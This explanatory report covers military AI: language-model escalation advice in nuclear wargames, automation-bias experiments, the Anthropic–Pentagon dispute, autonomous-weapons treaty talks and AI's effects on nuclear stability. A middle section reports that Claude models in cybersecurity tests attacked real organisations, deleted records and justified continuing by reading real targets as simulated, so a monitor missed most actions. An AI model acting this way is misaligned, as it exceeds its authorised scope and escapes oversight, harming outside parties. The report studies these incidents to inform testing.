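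The percentages themselves don't apply to real advice. Researchers chose scenarios in which nuclear weapons were relevant, while most of a military staff's questions will have nothing to do with them. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and probably a newer model.

GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline is more worrying, despite the small number of games. Tong Zhao, a nuclear security researcher at Princeton whom Jacobs quotes, expects planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is very short. If the pattern held outside the game, officials would rely on a model most when it was most likely to recommend escalation. An armed force could check for this before a crisis by running its own system through the same scenario many times, with and without a deadline, and counting the nuclear recommendations in each version.

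## Can people keep control of military AI?

When governments promise that people will stay in control of military AI, they often mean that an officer can reject a model's advice. But control can also mean that a system does what its operators intend, or that a government or company decides who may use it and for what. An armed force can have one of these without the others. For example, a weapon that always did what its operators intended would also obey a government that used it illegally.

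### Human approval

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the system once it is running. Navies have used on-the-loop weapons for decades, because a missile approaching a ship may leave the crew only seconds to respond. The crew of an American warship can switch its Phalanx gun to automatic, and the gun will select incoming missiles and fire at them until somebody stops it.

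Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without further approval after a person activates them. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when, or where. Such weapons don't have to use AI, and one example is a naval mine that explodes when it senses a ship's magnetic field.

Human approval is only useful if the person can tell real targets from false ones, which is hard when targets are rare. Suppose software scans 10,000 objects in satellite images, 100 of which are real targets, and correctly classifies 95% of the targets and 95% of the other objects. It would flag 95 targets and 495 other objects (5% of 9,900), so only 16% of the 590 flagged objects would be real targets.

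An officer who spends 20 seconds on each flagged object needs three hours and 17 minutes to check them all. If the officer judges 90% of them correctly, about 86 real targets and 50 wrong ones get approved. But if the commander wants an answer in half an hour, the officer has three seconds per object. If rushing makes the officer approve half of the false alarms, about 248 wrong targets get approved, nearly three-quarters of all approvals.

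A commander can change these numbers before the review starts by deciding how certain the software must be to flag an object. The stricter setting below is also hypothetical.

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Other objects flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Share of flagged objects that are real targets | 16% | 45% |
| Review time at 20 seconds each | 3 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour |
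| Wrong targets approved by an officer who is right 90% of the time | 50 | 10 |

The stricter setting misses 20 real targets instead of five, so a commander under attack might well reject it. The setting can matter more than the review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check targets from the Lavender system were probably wrong. It argues that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept.

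An armed force could also add reviewers. Twenty officers could check all 590 objects in about ten minutes. But targeting software is appealing partly because it saves staff. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps that used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 558 civilians played drone operators in a simulation. In each round, they briefly saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall the mark. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether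 to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In the second, their accuracy fell from 65% before the advice to 41% after the robot disagreed, which is worse than chance. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

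Participants had some reason to change their answers. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, got no feedback on how well they were doing, and, in the second experiment, rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to assume without any evidence that the robot was competent. A soldier whose own army supplied the software has more reason to assume this.

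Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI system or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When only trials with wrong advice were counted and differences between the groups were adjusted for, the estimates were about 8% and 18%.

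They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The analysis used 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 that should have included AI advice, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

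The comparison between the groups also has weaknesses. The public scored only 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, while the cadets scored 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates allow for this, but the cadets also took the survey three years later. They were answering a 12-minute questionnaire for a little course credit, which is very different from choosing targets in a war after a night without sleep. Still, there is hardly any other experimental evidence from people in military training.

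The gap between the two studies is much larger than the gap between cadets and civilians. The most likely reason is that participants in the easier aircraft rounds could check the advice against a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory to rely on. An officer who sees only a label and a confidence score has similarly little to check the advice against. Reviewers therefore need evidence of their own, such as the original image or a report from another sensor. Asking them to decide before they see the software's answer, as is often recommended, may not be enough, because participants in both studies did that and many still changed their minds.

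Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy. An armed force that exaggerated its test results would influence careful officers in the same way.

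Better software may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve many requests stop reading them closely. It also argues that people lose the skills to spot errors once software does most of the work. The paper covers AI agents in general, but a fighter pilot has even less time to check requests than an office worker. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot supervising drones might not notice that the software has wrongly listed a civilian aircraft as a threat.

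Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and giving them regular practice without AI. An armed force could also measure the problem by adding known false targets to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve. Airports already test their X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the scans of bags.

People can also reject correct information from a machine. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Human approval is a useful check, but its value depends on the reviewer's time, evidence and training.

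### Whether systems do what their operators intend

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outside organisation's accounts but stopped when it concluded the target was real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the test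 from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures and said the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise. By September, the company thought this was too generous. When its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide anything or had any goal beyond the assigned task.

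The company had not seen misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. That matters for armed forces, which also rely on exercises to decide whether a system is ready. The incidents involved seven test runs, and Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records in which a model might have had internet access, which suggests a failure rate of very roughly one in 20,000 runs. An armed force that tested a system 300 times would have only about a 1.5% chance of seeing such a failure. If it then used the system 340 times a day, the average pace of American strikes in the war with Iran, it could expect a failure about every two months.

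More testing would help, but the choice of tests matters at least as much. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In a later simulation of such a case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a military equivalent, testers would need to check that a drone returns to base when it can't find its assigned target but can see something similar outside its permitted area.

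Armed forces can't rely on telling a system that it is in an exercise, or on the system's explanation of what it is doing. A system is dangerous if it treats real events as a drill or behaves well only when it classifies events as real. In the worst incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because the model's written reasoning described the attack as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic showed it the instructions, actions and results without the reasoning. Clear limits also seem to help. None of the instructions stated which systems the models could attack, and Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

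These cases support only cautious conclusions. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but this offers little reassurance about military cyber commands, whose ordinary work includes cyberattacks. The company was also investigating its own products, though it has given the research group METR wide access for an independent inquiry.

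### Who decides how the military uses AI

Anthropic has also been in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the US military may use Claude. The dispute began in negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers should not dictate how.

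On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports.

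Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. She also found that the company had no hidden access to models running in national security systems.

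The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law on 25 September. It had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The question was whether the company could stop its model from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

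The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. In September, Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) reported that the department planned to finish moving its classified work to other models within weeks. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because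 it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The government and the developer each have a reasonable argument for control. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander can't plan around a model that might refuse an order halfway through an operation. But the developer usually knows best where its model fails. The incidents Anthropic reported are good evidence that current models aren't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, though they are also evidence that the developer can't fully control its model.

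The Pentagon seems willing to accept some limits from suppliers. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI describes the terms accurately, the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was at least partly about who enforces the limits, and about Anthropic's public criticism, as Lin found.

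### American rules

No American statute bans autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" can include them. The main rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

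In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy aimed at speed and "military AI dominance". Defense One (2026) reports that the strategy requires "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services. Its section on "Responsible AI" rejects "utopian idealism" and forbids models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The strategy also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

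Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so it seems the board could waive parts of it. The wording of a contract matters so much partly because a department can change its own policy at any time but needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract.

### International rules and talks

Governments have held three summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. None of these documents is binding. The Political Declaration on military AI, which Washington launched in 2023 and nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is also not binding,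 but it calls for states to train personnel to reduce automation bias, the problem that Kahn and colleagues studied.

The UN talks could produce binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols already restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years on the elements of a possible agreement and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN committee. The experts left open whether the agreement would be binding. Reaching Critical Will reported that early in 2026 some delegates complained that previously agreed language on predictability and reliability had disappeared from the draft, and that one delegate wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow meaningful human control.

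Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention. Those 66 are just over half of the parties, but the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

The convention's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Although Ukraine uses AI-guided drones in its defence, it was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про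 обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

The parties compromised on a two-year process. The expert group will develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The states have committed to writing an agreement, which they had not done in over a decade of talks, but the countries that opposed a treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

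### The case for a binding ban

Few governments propose to ban every weapon with some autonomy. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest.

Supporters argue that attackers can't meet their existing legal duties with such weapons. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. To judge whether harm is disproportionate, they must weigh it against the attack's military value, which can change within minutes. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will strike, or when, can hardly assess the harm or the value. It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible if the weapon kills the wrong people, because the commander, programmer and manufacturer can each blame the others.

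The UN human rights office adds that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. A ban wouldn't remove the software from the internet, but it could discourage companies from making and exporting finished weapons in large numbers. There is a precedent in the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before any army had used them widely and which has largely held.

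### The case against

Opponents reply that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so an attack that would be illegal with a rifle would also be illegal with a robot. They also argue that a machine might identify targets more accurately than a frightened soldier. That could be true for tanks or radars in open country, but it is much less convincing for people, because a civilian and a fighter without a uniform may look identical to any sensor.

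Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous within hours, and no inspector could see the change from outside. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. A government that obeyed the ban might suspect its rivals of cheating without being able to prove it. Blinding lasers were easier to give up because armies had little need for them, whereas autonomy solves the urgent problem of jamming. If the law required a working radio link for every strike, an enemy could stop the strikes by jamming the link.

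A treaty without the main military powers could still have some effect. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the UN convention after consensus failed there. Most countries joined, and production and trade fell sharply even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But in 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave that treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. States that fear a neighbor would probably treat a ban on autonomous weapons the same way.

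The difficulty of enforcement is a strong argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but less so against banning only those that target people. Armies have a weaker case for these weapons than for automatic missile defences, and investigators can sometimes recover software from a crashed drone. A narrow ban would also settle part of the dispute over Claude, at least in countries that joined, because "any lawful use" would no longer include the banned weapons.

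## Would AI make war between nuclear powers more likely?

AI is more likely to raise the risk of nuclear war indirectly, by making a government fear that an enemy could destroy its nuclear weapons before it could use them. AI might find hidden missiles and submarines, leave leaders less time to decide, or cause a false alarm. It might also give one country such a lead that its rivals consider attacking while they still can. In some of these areas, AI could also make war less likely. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to prevent nuclear war, because no government has said it would let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.

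### Why hidden weapons matter

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides strategic stability into crisis stability, which concerns the incentive to strike first, and arms-race stability, which concerns the incentive to build more weapons. Both depend on second-strike forces.

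Suppose a leader in a crisis puts the loss at 100 if the enemy launches a nuclear strike first, 80 if their own side does, and zero if neither does. The loss from striking first is still high because the enemy's surviving weapons would destroy many cities. Striking first then makes sense only if the leader thinks the enemy is more than 80% likely to attack. If new sensors allowed a first strike to destroy nearly all the enemy's weapons, and so cut the loss from 80 to 20, striking first would make sense at any likelihood above 20%. The enemy can make the same calculation, so it would have more reason to expect an attack, and therefore more reason to strike first itself.

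Vulnerable weapons also encourage arms races. A state that wants 20 missile launchers to survive an attack needs 40 if its rival can destroy half of them, 200 if its rival can destroy 90%, and 2,000 if its rival can destroy 99%.

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, an early RAND study, Geist and Lohn (2018) point out that the aims of nuclear strategy conflict. A massive, automatic response is the best deterrent to a surprise attack, but it is dangerous in a crisis, when someone might misread a radar screen. They also note that AI could be destabilizing just by casting doubt on whether a state could retaliate, even if it didn't make nuclear war winnable.

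### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Russia and China keep some of their missiles on mobile launchers, which can disperse in a crisis. Suppose an attacker tries to destroy 100 of these launchers at once. If it has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, an average of 10 will survive. The chance that none survives is 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 3 in 100,000.

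| Attacker's performance | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys each launcher with probability 0.9, independently | 10 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Destroys each with probability 0.99, independently | 1 | 37% |
| Destroys each with probability 0.999, independently | 0.1 | 90% |
| 90% of the time, destroys each with probability 0.99; otherwise, with probability 0.09 | 10 | 33% |

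At 0.99, the attacker still has a 63% chance of facing at least one surviving launcher, which could destroy a city. Few leaders would accept that risk. But the defender wouldn't feel safe relying on one launcher, since it might break down or its warheads might not get past missile defences. A capability too weak to persuade a sensible attacker to strike can therefore still frighten the defender into keeping its missiles ready to fire. Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than one that already works.

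The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. The launchers may share a type of camouflage, and the attacker relies on the same software and communications network to find them all. A trick that hides one launcher may hide most of them. In the last row of the table, the attack usually works very well but occasionally fails almost completely. An average of 10 launchers survive, as in the first row, but the chance that none survives is more than ten thousand times higher. There is also a 10% chance that about 91 survive, so a leader can learn very little from the average.

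An attacker would also struggle to find out which row describes its own system. It could practise tracking launchers in peacetime, but the defender might save its best decoys and hiding places for a war.

Decoys help the defender even if the attacker knows where every object is. Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model in which a mobile launcher moves while the weapon is in flight. At 40 km/h, a launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes. In the model, the attacker therefore needs three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover a single launcher at that flight time. An attacker with 300 of the larger warheads could cover 100 launchers. If the defender added 100 decoys that the attacker couldn't tell from real launchers, those warheads would cover only half of the 200 targets, and about 50 launchers would survive.

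Shorter flight times help the attacker a great deal, because halving the time cuts the area a mobile launcher could have reached to a quarter. In the model, accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby need only one or two warheads per launcher. At flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work. This would make the threat more believable, since a president is more likely to order a conventional attack than a nuclear one.

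### What RAND's experts thought in 2017

Geist and Lohn based their study on three workshops in May and June 2017, where nuclear specialists and AI researchers discussed the period up to 2040. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, who seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly damage strategic stability, but not on how it might do so.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into three groups. "Complacents" thought that AI would have too little data to track launchers or advise on nuclear war, and that decoys would still fool it in 2040. "Alarmists" thought that a tracking system would be dangerous as soon as an enemy believed it worked, because a frightened state might strike first or build more weapons. "Subversionists" expected enemies to trick AI systems by hacking them, corrupting their training data or feeding them misleading inputs. Such tricks could help stability if they reassured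 a state that its launchers were hidden, but could harm it if a state was tempted to attack because it thought it could blind an enemy's warning system.

At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed, arguing that machine-learning systems are inherently easy to fool.

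The optimists' case was mainly about the long term. Participants thought the riskiest time would be just after AI gained a new ability, when errors were most likely. Later systems might make fewer mistakes than people. Better intelligence could also make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, which might let states feel safe with fewer weapons. But Geist and Lohn thought this would require rivals to have equally good intelligence, peaceful intentions and justified confidence in their systems, in which case they would hardly need AI to keep the peace.

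The Complacents now look wrong about AI, but they may still be right about finding launchers. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect AI to play parts of military wargames at a superhuman level by 2040, and gave the computer game StarCraft as a step towards that. DeepMind's software reached the game's top league in 2019. But finding a launcher in a forest also requires a sensor overhead at the right moment, which better software doesn't provide. RAND's newer work on hiding and finding in conventional war rests on the same point.

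### Submarines, silos and the cost of finding them

States are already reacting to the possibility that AI will expose their weapons, and their reactions can be expensive and dangerous even if their fears are wrong. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper that argues AI, new sensors and underwater drones could threaten America's missile submarines, and proposes road-mobile missiles as a backup. According to Geist and Lohn, Russia once planned to rely on mobile missiles, but fear that the United States could find them seems to have led it to reinvest in large missiles in fixed silos. Silos are easy targets, so Russia may have to launch these missiles before an attack arrives.

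*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could make a disarming strike possible. An attacker would have to stop the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and shoot down any missiles that survived. The attacker's leaders would also have to overcome their reluctance to kill millions of civilians. Pimpale argues that physics doesn't rule any of this out and that cost has been the main obstacle. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth.

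A country with such an advantage could afford thousands of radar satellites to spot submarines by their wakes, lasers to detect them down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones to follow them. It could also put tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks could reduce the deaths from a strike to tens of thousands.

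The figures don't fully support this. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the price of the interceptor needed to stop it from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts would bring the interceptor to $1 million, so neither side would have a cost advantage.

Even a tenfold reduction in cost looks ambitious. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies to argue that much of the cost of aerospace hardware is office work. Research, development and administration make up about 50% to 70% of the companies' spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to eliminate at least two-thirds of the remaining spending, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper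 too, and defence contractors may have more paperwork to automate. A large reduction is therefore possible, but the argument depends on several optimistic assumptions all being true.

The attacker would also need to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers and silos at once. If it had a 90% chance against each, and those chances were independent, it would succeed against all three only 73% of the time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers more exotic methods, such as tiny drones that jam the missiles' launch mechanisms, and expects that these could leave dozens of warheads working.

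A reliable disarming strike against Russia or China by 2030 seems very unlikely. The United States does not plan to launch the first of its new radar satellites until 2028. But a government that expects to become vulnerable in 2035 has to order new submarines or silos well before then, so fear of such a strike could drive an arms race this decade.

### Less time to decide

A government that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can plan to fire them before the enemy's warheads land, which is called launch on warning. American and Russian forces both have this option, and the US government claims that China may be developing it. A retired Chinese missile officer quoted by Su and colleagues said in 2020 that China could respond "within a few minutes", before an enemy's weapons landed.

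AI could give leaders more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons before incoming missiles land. Suppose enemy missiles will arrive in ten minutes, analysts need three minutes to confirm the attack, and the forces need three more to carry out a launch order. The president has four minutes to decide. If software cut the confirmation to one minute, the president would have six. The extra time would help a country that already plans to launch on warning. But a more cautious country, which had planned to wait for the explosions, might conclude from the same software that launching on warning was now practical.

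The war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 showed how little time a country can have to assess an incoming missile. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster.

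The adviser may have wanted to make India look reckless, and the missile's speed and target probably mattered more than its guidance software. Still, 45 seconds is too short for a cabinet discussion, even with better software. Pakistan would gain more from making sure its leaders and weapons could survive a strike, since it could then wait before responding.

Leaders might also consult language models during these minutes. In simulated nuclear crises, the models' advice was unstable, and one model became far more aggressive under a deadline.

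### False alarms and missed attacks

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching, and its screen showed the warning as highly reliable. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* describes his reasons. He knew that the government had rushed the system into service, technicians couldn't find the missiles on radar, and it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

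AI could reduce such errors by comparing data from many sensors. But how much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. For a hypothetical warning system that detects 99% of real attacks, the table shows the chance that an alarm is real, using invented figures for the likelihood of an attack on a given day.

| False alarms | Peacetime (1 in 1,000,000 chance of attack) | Severe crisis (1 in 100 chance) |
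|---|---|---|
| One day in 1,000 | 0.1% | 91% |
| One day in 10,000 | 1% | 99% |

In peacetime, the officer should dismiss an alarm from either system. In a severe crisis, the better system gives a false alarm only a tenth as often, but when it does, officers who trust it will be almost certain the missiles are real. So better software makes a mistaken launch less likely overall, but the remaining mistakes are harder for someone like Petrov to catch.

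Developers would also struggle to know the system's true error rate, because there has never been a nuclear exchange and they have to train and test on simulations. Geist and Lohn note that people lack real experience of nuclear war too. But Petrov could draw on general knowledge of how wars start, while a narrow classifier has only the patterns in its training data.

A missed attack can be as dangerous as a false alarm. According to research that Su and colleagues cite, China's worry about failing to notice a fast or stealthy strike pushes it towards more automation. An enemy might also try to make the defender's system miss an attack. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker who believes it has found a pattern of launches that the defender's AI will classify as harmless. The attacker could be wrong and start a nuclear war.

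So far, AI seems to play a small part in nuclear command. According to The News (2026), SIPRI's 2026 yearbook says AI is used mainly in support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, though uncertainty is growing. Researchers disagree about how much AI's role in nuclear command matters. An analysis published by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, calls AI in nuclear command and control the gravest risk from military AI. But the foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) says the mixing of conventional and nuclear missions is arguably more worrying.

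There is good evidence for the second view. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones, some with AI guidance, damaged Russian early-warning radars and bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine had ordinary military reasons to hit the bombers, which were firing missiles at its cities. But losing a radar looks much the same to Russia whether Ukraine is defending itself or the United States is preparing a first strike. In November 2024, Russia widened its stated conditions for nuclear use to include aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support. It did not use nuclear weapons after these attacks, so a strike on nuclear forces doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war, but further strikes would still be dangerous.

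### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time China had said so at that level. The United States, the UK and France had made a similar commitment in a 2022 joint paper. Pakistan endorsed a 2024 summit document that mentions human control and involvement in nuclear decisions.

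These five states fit the count by SIPRI (2025), which found explicit commitments from just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states. Counts that reach seven presumably include looser statements. For example, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2024 that replacing people in the decision was "currently impractical", which describes the technology but isn't a promise. In India, retired officers have argued for human control, but the government has no clear official position. Israel doesn't discuss its nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system, but it doesn't specify that a machine would launch the strike.

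Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches are easy to make, because leaders have never wanted to give up that control. Even the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic "Dead Hand" in the 1980s but reportedly chose a version called Perimetr, which would have passed launch authority to officers if the leadership was out of contact. A person still had to act.

Most of the statements cover only the final decision to launch, so a president who ordered a launch because of a faulty AI warning would still be keeping the promise. The 2022 American policy goes further by requiring a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. Su and colleagues found that states have not defined which actions those are.

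Some non-nuclear states object to such promises. Their officials worry that a rule about human control could make it seem acceptable for people to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the point from its 2023 declaration on military AI because of this concern.

No outsider can verify the promises. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but neither can show whether an officer thinks independently or just approves what the software recommends. A state that opened its warning software to inspection would also show its enemy how to fool the software. The promises may still be useful because they give officials inside each government an argument against automation and give diplomats a starting point for talks.

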